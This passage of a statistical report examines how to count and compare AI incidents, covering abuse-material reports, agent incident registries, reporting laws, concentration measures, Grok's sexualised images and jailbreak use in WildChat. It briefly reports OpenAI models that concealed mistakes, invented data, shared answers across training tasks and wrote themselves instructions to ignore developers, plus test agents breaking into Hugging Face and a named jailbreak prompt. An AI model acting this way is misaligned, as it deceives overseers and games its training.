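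The next ban count will be no easier to interpret, because two changes could raise it even if people's use of Claude stays the same. Anthropic expanded its detection again in August and September, and a new policy took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that the policy excludes companies controlled from unsupported regions, even if they are based elsewhere.

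### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% of them (12,614) came from *hash matching*, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known abuse images. These reports mainly measure what people upload to Claude, since the images were already known to investigators. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. (The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total.)

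Anthropic's figure for the previous half-year was 5,005 "pieces of content". One report can contain several pieces, so comparing that figure with the 14,632 reports from hash matching and the classifier gives only a minimum growth rate. If each report contained at least one piece, the amount of content rose at least 2.9-fold. Better detection and growth in the number of users could each explain some of that rise.

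The national totals are even harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes a roughly 85-fold increase, from 4,700 reports in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, based on NCMEC data cited by Childlight, a child-safety institute. But these reports are tips. Several may concern the same child or image, and many don't establish AI's role. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) includes the researchers' warning that the reports aren't confirmed cases.

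A single company could account for most of such a rise. If a developer scanned a huge collection of web images before training a model on it, found 300,000 known abuse images and reported each one, the national total of AI-linked reports would rise by 300,000, even though nobody had used AI to make any of the images. The developer would also appear to be the worst company in the country because it had checked its data. Before treating the increase as growth in AI-generated abuse, an analyst would need to break down the total by reporting company and separate images that a model generated from files that people uploaded or that turned up in training data.

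The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counts AI-generated images that it has identified itself. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey) reports that the hotline found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the pace per half-year rose about 2.8-fold. This is better evidence that AI-generated material is spreading, because the count excludes unconfirmed tips, but it still depends on where the hotline's staff look and how many of them are looking. The American count for 2025 was nearly 90 times the British one, mostly because the two organisations count different things.

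### Agents in tests and in real use

The tens of thousands of agent incidents that Axios reported in September 2026, according to Marcus, can't become a rate until somebody separates test runs from the tasks that customers gave the agents. Testers often try to make an agent fail, and they watch it closely while they do. Both the incident rate and the reporting probability are therefore likely to be much higher in tests. Here is how that could play out at one lab, with invented numbers:

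| | Test runs | Customers' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 1,000 million |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate per million tasks | 20,000 | 100 |
| Reporting probability | 90% | 5% |
| Recorded cases | 18,000 | 5,000 |

The lab would have recorded 23,000 cases, 78% of them from tests, although 83% of the misbehaviour occurred during customer use. A journalist who divided all 23,000 by the number of customer tasks would get 23 per million, less than a quarter of the true rate for customers. The two kinds of case also differ in harm. A mistake in a sealed test usually hurts nobody, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test are an exception.

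OpenAI's disclosures can cover very different cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that invented missing data and tried to conceal mistakes during training, and others that used an internal software store to pass answers between supposedly separate training exercises. An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions and disclosed them as one incident. Training episodes like these don't belong in a rate per customer task.

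The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. The company has since introduced a faster procedure, in which any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, such as those involving other companies, take longer. OpenAI can also delay publishing details for legal or security reasons. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

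The procedure is voluntary, and Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared standard for what to disclose. If it works, OpenAI will publish more incidents than before even if its models behave no worse, and more than a competitor that keeps its cases private. Analysts should mark September 2026 as a break in OpenAI's series and avoid comparing numbers from before and after it.

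Cases also reach the public through outside researchers, whose interests affect what gets recorded. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they declare. They sorted the records by how each case came to light:

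| How the case surfaced | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by whoever found it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this isn't the share of agent failures that cause harm, because the figure depends mainly on how many researchers were publishing vulnerabilities at the time. Among the 336 records where a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the 75 records from one security researcher's website, none of which involved real harm, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

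The same selection can create a false link between autonomy and harm. Among those 336 records, 8% of cases with simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. But researchers published many harmless demonstrations involving assistants, while cases with fully autonomous agents more often came from real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of case types, the shares involving real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but the registry data aren't enough to tell.

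Kumar and colleagues warn against using the counts in their registry to estimate how often agents fail or to rank companies. Companies with well-run disclosure programmes have more records, and hardly anyone publishes a case in which a safeguard worked. The registry also has no data on how much agents are used, and it relied on searches in English. Researchers can't estimate its reporting probability by comparing lists, either, because the sources weren't independent. The 602 candidate records came from 17 overlapping kinds of source and included 115 duplicates, but that overlap doesn't indicate how many cases nobody disclosed.

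### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could reduce these differences between companies, as it did for driverless cars in California. Three laws require such reporting for AI, though not all of them apply yet.

| Law | Who reports | Usual deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring or medical devices | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
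| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

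The EU's duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, reporting in the EU falls mainly on the developers of the largest models.

The definitions are also narrow, so California's reports would not include the pharmacy customer with damaged kidneys. SB 53 covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen or altered model files or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This category excludes deception in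 tests designed to provoke it, so the law partly separates testing from real use, which news reports often fail to do.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymized and will combine incidents from all companies, so readers won't be able to calculate a rate for any one company.

None of these duties requires a company to report how many conversations or tasks its models handled. The closest thing to a denominator in European law is the average number of monthly users in the EU, which the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish. Anthropic publishes reports under that law, but only for the features of its Claude website that the law covers. California's rules for driverless cars go further and require companies testing them to report their miles as well as their collisions.

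Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend mandatory reporting to all types of incident, with deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days depending on severity, and to limit the legal liability of companies that voluntarily report near misses. This would raise the number of known incidents that companies report, but it wouldn't make anyone look harder for unknown ones. In Europe the deadline runs from the day a provider becomes aware of an incident, and in California from the day the developer discovers it. Lab B, which misses 70% of its incidents, could obey all these laws and still file fewer reports than lab A. To correct for that, a regulator would need each company to report its total use and have its detection tested, for example with planted violations.

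## Measuring concentration and separating it from chance

After counting the incidents and allowing for unequal reporting, the analyst checks whether a few deployments account for most of them. Measuring this concentration takes only simple arithmetic. Working out how much of it is due to chance is harder, and when incidents are rare, chance alone can make them look highly concentrated.

### Top share, Lorenz curve and Gini coefficient

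Suppose ten deployments cause 40 incidents in a year:

| Deployment | Incidents | Cumulative share of deployments | Cumulative share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 8 | 20% | 70% |
| C | 4 | 30% | 80% |
| D | 3 | 40% | 87.5% |
| E | 2 | 50% | 92.5% |
| F | 1 | 60% | 95% |
| G | 1 | 70% | 97.5% |
| H | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| I | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| J | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A *top share* is the fraction of all incidents that comes from a given percentage of actors, those with the most incidents. Here, the top 10% is deployment A, with 50% of the incidents, and the top 20% is A and B, with 70%. Top shares are easy to understand, but people can choose the cut-off to get a dramatic figure.

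The *Lorenz curve* shows every cut-off at once. It is a graph with the cumulative share of deployments along the bottom and the cumulative share of incidents up the side, so the last two columns of the table are its points. If every deployment had four incidents, the graph would be a straight diagonal line. The further it bulges above the diagonal, the more concentrated the incidents are. (Economists use the same curve for incomes but usually start with the poorest people, so theirs sags below the diagonal.)

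The *Gini coefficient* turns the curve into one number. It is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It equals 0 if all actors have the same count and approaches 1 if one actor among many has everything. To calculate it without drawing the graph, rank the deployments from 1 (fewest incidents) to 10 (most), multiply each count by its rank and add up the results. That gives 349 here, and then:

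Gini = (2 × 349 ÷ 40 − 11) ÷ 10 = 0.645

The 40 is the number of incidents, the 10 is the number of deployments, and the 11 is the number of deployments plus one.

### When actors outnumber incidents

As with US malpractice payments, some concentration is unavoidable when incidents are rare. If a lab's model is in 1,000 deployments and they cause 20 incidents in a year, at most 2% of deployments account for all of them. This concentration is not evidence that those deployments are worse than the rest.

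Criminologists ran into this problem when they studied how much of a city's crime happens on its worst streets. *Measuring Marginal Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2021) gives the example of New York, which has about 120,000 street segments (each one side of a block) and 300 homicides a year. Even if no two homicides happened on the same segment, 0.25% of segments would account for all the homicides.

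Chance spreads crimes less evenly than that, because some streets get two at random. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, a 2020 working paper by the same researchers, simulated crimes scattered at random over 1,000 imaginary streets. With 50 crimes, the top 2.4% of streets had half of them. With 1,000 crimes, an average of one per street, the top 20% had half. Even with an average of ten crimes per street, fewer than 40% of streets accounted for half the crime, although every street had the same risk.

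### What chance would give Australia's doctors

Black, Hyman and Lerner (2019), in *Physicians with multiple paid medical malpractice claims*, ask whether such doctors are "outliers or just unlucky". To answer that for the Australian complaints, an analyst has to know how the complaints would be distributed among doctors by chance alone.

The *Poisson distribution* describes it. If events happen independently and every actor has the same average number of events, *m*, then the probability that an actor has exactly *x* events is:

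P(x) = e^(−m) × m^x ÷ x!

Here e is about 2.718, and x! means x × (x − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

Assume for now that Australia had 70,000 practising doctors. The 18,907 complaints then come to 0.27 per doctor. If complaints struck at random, the formula gives these numbers:

| Complaints | Share of doctors | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 53,437 |
| One | 20.6% | 14,428 |
| Two | 2.8% | 1,948 |
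| Three or more | 0.27% | 188 |

If all doctors were equally likely to attract a complaint, the top 3% would be 2,100 doctors, made up of the 188 with three or more complaints and 1,912 of those with two. Together they would have about 4,400 complaints, or 23% of the total, so chance alone could produce nearly half of the observed 49%. The Gini coefficient would be 0.79, a high value, even though the doctors had the same underlying risk.

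Chance can't plausibly explain the rest of the 49%. If these complaints were distributed at random, fewer than one doctor in the whole country would be expected to have five or more, but the study includes a general practitioner with ten.

The figure of 70,000 doctors was only an assumption. Bismark and colleagues write that the seven states and territories in their study had 90% of the nation's 88,000 registered doctors, which is 79,200. The mean is then 0.24 complaints per doctor, and chance would give the top 3% of doctors about 24% of the complaints.

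That comparison still isn't quite right, because the 49% covers only six of the seven places. It excludes New South Wales, for which the researchers had only a few years of data. The mean for the other six can be estimated from the study's percentages. The same doctors make up 15% of those with a complaint and 3% of all doctors, so about one doctor in five had a complaint. Those who did had 1.98 complaints each on average, which works out to about 0.40 per doctor across all doctors.

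| | Mean per doctor | Share of top 1% | Share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, 70,000 doctors | 0.27 | 8% | 23% |
| Chance, 79,200 doctors | 0.24 | 9% | 24% |
| Chance, six states and territories | 0.40 | 7% | 17% |
| Observed | | 25% | 49% |

The third row is the fairest baseline, although it uses rounded percentages. The 1.98 is also uncertain, because dividing 18,907 complaints by 11,148 doctors gives only 1.70, which would raise the 17% to 19%. Under any of these baselines, the top 3% had at least twice as many complaints as expected by chance.

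### Letting the rates differ

The Poisson baseline can show that chance alone doesn't explain the concentration, but it doesn't measure how much the actors' rates differ. To measure that, an analyst needs a model in which each actor has its own rate.

This idea goes back to studies of factory accidents in the First World War. According to Farewell and Johnson (2015), in *Major Greenwood (1880–1949)*, the medical statistician Greenwood joined the health section of Britain's Ministry of Munitions and wrote a report on industrial accidents with Hilda Woods. In 1920 he and the statistician George Udny Yule developed it into a paper that generalised the Poisson distribution so that some workers could be more liable to accidents than others. The paper helped start decades of research on "accident proneness".

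The *gamma-Poisson model* draws each actor's underlying rate from a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and can be nearly symmetrical or very lopsided. It then draws the actor's count from a Poisson distribution with that rate as its mean. The resulting counts follow a *negative binomial distribution*.

The gamma distribution's *shape parameter*, *k*, measures how much the underlying rates differ. A large *k* means the actors have nearly the same rate, and a small *k* means most have rates close to zero and a few have very high ones.

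| Shape *k* | Share of expected incidents from the riskiest 3% |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 3% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.12 | 42% |

These shares don't depend on how common incidents are, so *k* is a fairer way to compare rare and common kinds of incidents than raw top shares are.

The simplest way to estimate *k* uses the mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In a Poisson distribution the two are equal. If the variance is larger, the counts show *overdispersion*, and:

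k = mean² ÷ (variance − mean)

The Australian doctors received a mean of about 0.40 complaints each. The study's figures imply a variance of about 1.69, more than four times the mean, so *k* is roughly 0.12. A gamma-Poisson model with that shape predicts that the top 1% of doctors receive 24% of complaints and the top 3% receive about 48%, close to the observed 25% and 49%.

Chance accounts for only a small part of the 48%. In the same model, the 3% of doctors with the highest underlying rates would be expected to have 42% of complaints, so most of the concentration comes from lasting differences between doctors.

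The model also works for the US malpractice payments that Hyman and colleagues studied. Their totals for 2014 to 2018 give a *k* of about 0.135, estimated using only the mean and the number of physicians with no claim. The model then predicts about 900 physicians with three or more claims, close to the actual 883. It overestimates the number with exactly two claims, predicting about 4,060 when there were 3,246.

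A small *k* doesn't explain why the rates differ. It would be just as small if some doctors treated far more patients. Research on accident proneness has had this problem from the beginning. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* cites a meta-analysis in which more people had repeated injuries than chance would predict, with an odds ratio of 1.40. Critics replied that such studies hadn't allowed enough for differences in people's circumstances. Someone who cycles to work through heavy traffic every day will have more crashes than someone who cycles on Sundays, even if both are careful riders.

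### Three corrections from research on crime

Criminologists have proposed several ways to remove the effect of sparse data. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, change what the Gini coefficient measures against. Ten crimes spread over ten places, one in each, give a Gini of 0. Delete five of the crimes and it jumps to 0.5, although no place has become more dangerous than before. Perfect equality has become impossible, because half a crime can't happen in each place. So they compare the data with the most equal distribution that is still possible:

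corrected Gini = 1 − (places ÷ crimes) × (1 − Gini)

The correction applies only when places outnumber crimes. The Hague had 7,135 assaults over three years and 14,375 street segments, and the raw Gini for assaults was 0.86. Break-ins, which were much more common, had a Gini of 0.73. The correction lowers the Gini for assaults to 0.72, so the two crimes are about equally concentrated.

This correction is easy to calculate, but it removes only part of the problem, because chance doesn't spread incidents as evenly as possible. If 1,000 incidents fall at random on 1,000 identical deployments, the Gini is about 0.52. The correction leaves that figure unchanged because there are as many incidents as deployments.

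Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues, in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, use the gamma-Poisson model instead. They fit it to the counts and use the shape parameter to draw the Lorenz curve of the underlying rates rather than of the counts. They tested this on 8,911 homicides in Chicago from 2001 to 2017, with the city divided into 6,524 squares. In a typical year, the worst squares had about 35% of homicides by the raw count but only about 15% by the corrected method. The raw count over all 17 years also gave about 15%, so the corrected method produced a similar estimate from one year of data.

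(The paper describes these squares as the worst 5%, which can't be right. Five per cent of the squares is 326, and Chicago had about 524 homicides in an average year. Even with no more than one homicide per square, 326 squares would have 62% of them. The published percentages fit the worst 1.5% or so. The comparison between the methods still holds.)

Chalfin and colleagues assume no particular distribution. They scatter the same number of crimes over the same streets at random, many times, and compare the average result with the real one. In New York, 1.2% of street segments had a quarter of all crimes, whereas under random scattering 14.8% of segments would have had that share. They call the difference, nearly 14 percentage points, the *marginal* concentration. For robbery, the figures were about 1% and 3%, a difference of only two points.

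The random baseline is the most transparent of the three corrections, but subtracting the observed share of segments from it can mislead. If chance alone would put a quarter of robberies on 3% of segments, the difference can never exceed three points, however concentrated robbery is. Dividing the baseline by the observed share shows that robberies were three times as concentrated as chance would make them, which is not negligible. An analyst should report both the difference and the ratio.

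Chalfin and colleagues found no difference between the concentration of murder in New York and the random baseline. They warn against concluding that murder isn't concentrated, because with so few events even a dangerous street will often have no murders or only one. Similarly, a lab's 20 incidents may look randomly distributed only because there are too few of them to reveal a bad product.

They also tested a method that ranks streets by last year's crimes and measures the share of this year's crimes that happen on the top 5%. Luck in the first year doesn't carry over to the second, so streets with identical risk would score about 5%. In New York the result was 51% for all crime and 4.4% for murder. Chalfin and colleagues object that this measures persistence as well as concentration, since crime could stay concentrated while moving to different streets. But persistence is what matters when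 deciding which deployments to watch next year.

### Concentration of incidents or of use?

All these methods assume that actors are equally exposed, which is a tolerable assumption for streets but a poor one for AI products. *GWRM*, an article on a statistics program, separates three sources of variation in counts: *randomness* (pure chance), *liability* (differences in exposure to the risk), and *proneness* (differences between the individuals themselves). A gamma-Poisson model fitted to bare counts combines liability and proneness in *k*.

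The program tries to separate them using a more elaborate distribution, but that depends on the distribution being the right one. Measured exposure is much better evidence. Here are the ten deployments again, with the number of conversations each one held:

| Deployment | Incidents | Conversations | Share of incidents | Share of conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10.0 million | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
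| B | 8 | 4.2 million | 20% | 21% | 0.95 |
| C | 4 | 1.8 million | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
| D | 3 | 1.6 million | 7.5% | 8% | 0.94 |
| E | 2 | 0.9 million | 5% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| F to J together | 3 | 1.5 million | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.0 |

Deployment A has half of the incidents because it has half of the conversations. Its rate is 2 per million, the same as the average for all ten deployments. If A had half of the incidents but only 2 million of the 20 million conversations, its share of incidents would be five times its share of conversations, and a regulator would have good reason to examine the product.

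An analyst can show this by redrawing the Lorenz curve, ordering the deployments by incident rate, highest first, and plotting the cumulative share of *conversations* along the bottom. For these ten products, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.645 to about 0.05.

The chance baseline needs the same change. The analyst scatters the incidents at random over conversations rather than deployments, so a product with ten times the use gets ten times as many incidents on average. In the gamma-Poisson model, each deployment's expected count becomes its exposure times its own rate, and *k* then measures differences between deployments in the rate per conversation.

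Ratios for small deployments are unreliable. Suppose deployment H had 300,000 of the conversations and one of the incidents. Its rate would be 3.3 per million, the highest of the ten, but a deployment with the average rate and the same number of conversations would have a 45% chance of at least one incident. One remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves estimates based on little data toward the average.

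Deployment A still matters after adjusting for exposure. Halving its incident rate would prevent ten incidents a year, while halving C's would prevent two. The raw top share is better for finding where the harm is, and the adjusted top share is better for identifying unusually dangerous products.

### Choices that change the answer

**Actors with no incidents.** Including or excluding deployments with no incidents changes the concentration measures, even though the harm stays the same. If the lab excludes I and J, deployment A becomes the top 12.5% of deployments instead of the top 10%, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.645 to 0.56. If the lab instead adds 90 abandoned products that nobody uses, the top 1% of deployments has half of the incidents and the Gini rises to 0.96.

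Published concentration figures for AI can depend heavily on which users are counted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that 20% of the people who posted paid requests on the image-sharing site Civitai made about half of the 4,847 requests. The site had roughly 3 million registered users, so fewer than 0.2% of them made all the requests.

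Some criminologists have tried to avoid the problem of sparse data by leaving out actors with no incidents. This works badly when there are about as many crimes as streets. In the simulation by Chalfin and colleagues with 1,000 crimes on 1,000 identical streets, just 34% of the streets with any crime had half of the crime, so it still looked concentrated.

A better rule is to include every actor that could have had an incident. *A novel rare event approach to measure the randomness and concentration*, a study of road accidents, notes that some map tiles have no accidents because they cover a river or a park. Similarly, an abandoned chatbot has no incidents because nobody uses it, so it should be left out. A busy chatbot with no incidents belongs in the calculation, because its clean record is evidence about its safety.

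Measured concentration depends on the length of the period. Suppose 1,000 identical deployments each cause an incident every 20 months on average. In a single month, the 3% of deployments with the most incidents would account for about 62% of all incidents by chance alone. Over a year their share would be 14%, and over ten years 6%. Comparing one lab's monthly figure with another's yearly figure would therefore be meaningless without a correction.

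Measuring over a longer period reduces the effect of luck but requires assuming that each actor's rate stays the same. Doctors' rates seem to change. Among US physicians with a paid claim in 2009–2013 but none in the five years before, 12.2% had another in 2014–2018, according to Hyman and colleagues. Among those whose only earlier claims dated from 2004–2008, 8.4% did. If rates never changed, the two figures should be about equal. Retirements in the second group may explain part of the gap, because the study assumed that nobody left the profession. For AI products, whose models change often, a ten-year average would be even less informative.

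The Poisson distribution assumes that one incident doesn't affect the chance of the next. Suppose somebody discovers how to make the pharmacy chatbot write the text of forged prescriptions and posts the trick on a forum. Fifty people try it that week, and the chatbot moves to the top of the table because of a single weakness.

Mohler and colleagues simulated events that set off further events in quick bursts. The 5% of places with the highest underlying rates should have had 22% of events. With 2,500 events, the raw count gave 57%, and even the gamma-Poisson method gave 52%. When the researchers used event timing to estimate which events had started a burst, and kept only those, the gamma-Poisson estimate fell to 29%. For AI incidents, an analyst could group the forged prescriptions that used the same trick and calculate concentration both by incident and by group.

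Triggering can also look exactly like a lasting difference between actors. In a *Pólya urn*, someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so a colour drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn later. In a similar way, actors who start out identical can end up with a few having many incidents and most having none. The resulting counts can follow the same negative binomial distribution as those from the gamma-Poisson model, so we can't tell from totals for one period which process produced them.

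Records of the same actors over several periods can help separate real differences in risk from chance. *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* followed people in two national surveys for twenty years and found that each additional misfortune raised the rate of further ones the next year by around 17%. A model of pure chance fitted the data poorly, and a model with unequal risks fitted much better. An urn model, in which each misfortune makes later ones more likely, fitted best.

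Sometimes a first incident makes people look more closely for later ones without making those more likely to happen. Suppose two products each cause 100 incidents a year, and the press normally reports 2% of them. If one product's first incident becomes a national story and reporters then find 20% of its other 99, the record will show about 21 incidents for that product and 2 for the other, although both are equally dangerous. No correction based on the counts alone can reveal this. A lab could check by having reviewers read equally large random samples of conversations from both products, if incidents are common enough to appear in the samples.

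## What is known about concentration in AI misuse and incidents

Published data show that a few products, users and companies account for much of recorded AI misuse and harm, far more than chance would produce. But hardly any of the data adjust for the amount of use, so it is usually unclear whether these few have a higher rate of harm or simply account for more of the use.

### Grok's sexualised images

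Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to undress people in photos, and it posted the results publicly. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, counted the images it posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026. According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody. Five other leading sites for such content averaged 79 an hour.

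If 79 is the average for each site, the five together produced 395 images an hour, and Grok produced 94% of the total for all six. The comparison leaves out smaller sites, private apps and images that people make on their own computers, so 94% isn't Grok's share of all such images.

Oh's 24-hour period also fell in the middle of a surge. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January. The surge began when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days before, Grok had posted 311,762 images, or about 1,440 an hour. If the sexualised share was already 41% to 65%, as estimated for the surge, Grok was posting 590 to 940 sexualised images an hour, 7 to 12 times the other sites' January average.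 The concentration therefore probably existed before the surge, which made it more extreme.

Four groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images without filtering them by content. A Google model labelled them, and Bouchaud checked 100 by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images.

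| Source | Images examined | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours of posts | 5–6 January | 85% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

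The newspaper's 41% works out to at least 1.8 million images in nine days, and the campaign group's 65% to about 3 million in eleven. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the group's raw count as 12,995 of 20,000, which has a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. The definitions differ substantially, since the newspaper made a cautious estimate and counted only women, while the campaign group included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample, which gives a margin of error of about 20% even if every label is correct.

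About half of the images in Bouchaud's sample, which mostly predates the surge, showed people in minimal attire. This suggests that sexualised images increased mainly because Grok made about 14 times as many images overall, rather than because a much larger share of them was sexualised.

The comparison with the five other sites doesn't adjust for use. Nearly every image made on a site built to undress people is an undressing image, so such a site may well have a higher rate per image than Grok. Oh's figures show where most of the images came from, but not which product was most likely to make one. A comparison with other general-purpose chatbots would be more informative, but nobody has published an equivalent count for ChatGPT or Gemini. The Star reports that ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualised clothing when tested. Since ChatGPT has a huge number of users, this makes it unlikely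 that Grok's lead came only from heavier use, but a brief test can't establish a rate.

*ShareChat* (2025) compares chatbots per conversation, using chats that people had shared publicly. Software flagged 11% to 13% of Grok conversations as toxic, compared with 3% to 4% for Perplexity, an AI search service. Grok's rate is about three or four times Perplexity's, whereas Oh's hourly counts differ by a factor of 85. "Toxic" here includes mere rudeness, and people may ask a search service different questions or share different kinds of chats, so even this smaller gap may not reflect the products.

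Incident databases can miss this kind of concentration. For example, a single OECD entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers about 3 million images.

### Deepfake requests on Civitai

It isn't clear how many people requested Grok's images. The 20,000 that Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each, but very different distributions could produce that average. If 99% of those users had requested one image each, the remaining 85 people would have requested 58% of the total.

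Ghosh and colleagues measured how concentrated requests are among users of Civitai, an image-sharing site. Users there can post a *bounty*, a request with a small reward (about $6 on average) for whoever makes the image or tool they want. The researchers examined bounties posted from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. For three overlapping categories, they drew Lorenz curves and calculated Gini coefficients, which are higher when requests are more concentrated.

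| Kind of request | Requests | Share from the top 20% of requesters | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of real people | 323 | 56% | 0.45 |
| Safe for work | About 2,500 | 53% | 0.41 |
| Not safe for work | About 2,300 | 49% | 0.37 |

These figures count only people who made at least one request of that kind, which limits how many people could have requested deepfakes. The bottom 80% of requesters made 44% of the deepfake requests, or about 142, so there were at most about 142 of them and at most about 178 requesters in total. The top 20% was therefore at most about 36 people, who made around five requests each.

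If all the requesters had been equally inclined to ask for deepfakes and differed only by chance, the top 20% would have made about 37% of the requests. This baseline uses a Poisson distribution that excludes zeros, because people who made no requests aren't in the data. The actual share was 56%, well above the baseline, so some people were more inclined to ask for deepfakes than others.

The users who made the most deepfake requests may have made more requests of every kind. The top group made 56% of deepfake requests, and other requests on the site were almost as concentrated, at 53%. The difference would have disappeared if the top group had made 20 fewer deepfake requests. To find out whether some users particularly favoured deepfakes, researchers would have to compare each user's deepfake requests with all of that user's requests.

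Many of these requests also broke no rule at the time. Civitai did not ban bounties for depictions of real people until August 2024, and only 24 of the 323 were sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe for work. But one request can lead to many deepfakes, because the most common type of bounty on the site asks for a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model something new, such as a particular person's face. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 deepfake add-ons on Civitai, downloaded close to 15 million times in total. The people who requested the most deepfakes therefore may not have caused the most harm.

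### Flagged messages in public chat logs

Chat logs contain ordinary conversations as well as misuse, so in principle researchers can use them to adjust misuse counts for how much people use the system. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 if they agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. It collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Most of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual.

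No published analysis seems to give the share of flagged conversations that comes from the most active users. The closest figures concern *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into producing something it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven popular jailbreaks that people had copied from the internet. These appeared 9,845 times, from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total. Had the same number of uses been spread across addresses at random, they would have come from about 9,600. The most common prompt, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times from 211 addresses.

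Chance can't explain this concentration, but heavy use might, because people who chat more have more opportunities to paste in a jailbreak. The researchers don't report how many conversations those addresses held. They also chose the seven prompts for being common in the data, and a prompt can become common because a few people use it repeatedly. Jailbreaks in general may therefore be less concentrated than these seven.

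WildChat also had no user accounts, so researchers can track a person only through a *hashed* internet address, a code that replaces the address and stays the same as long as the address does. Everybody on a university network may share one address, which makes hundreds of people look like one very active user. A person whose address changes looks like several people, and Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed mid-conversation.

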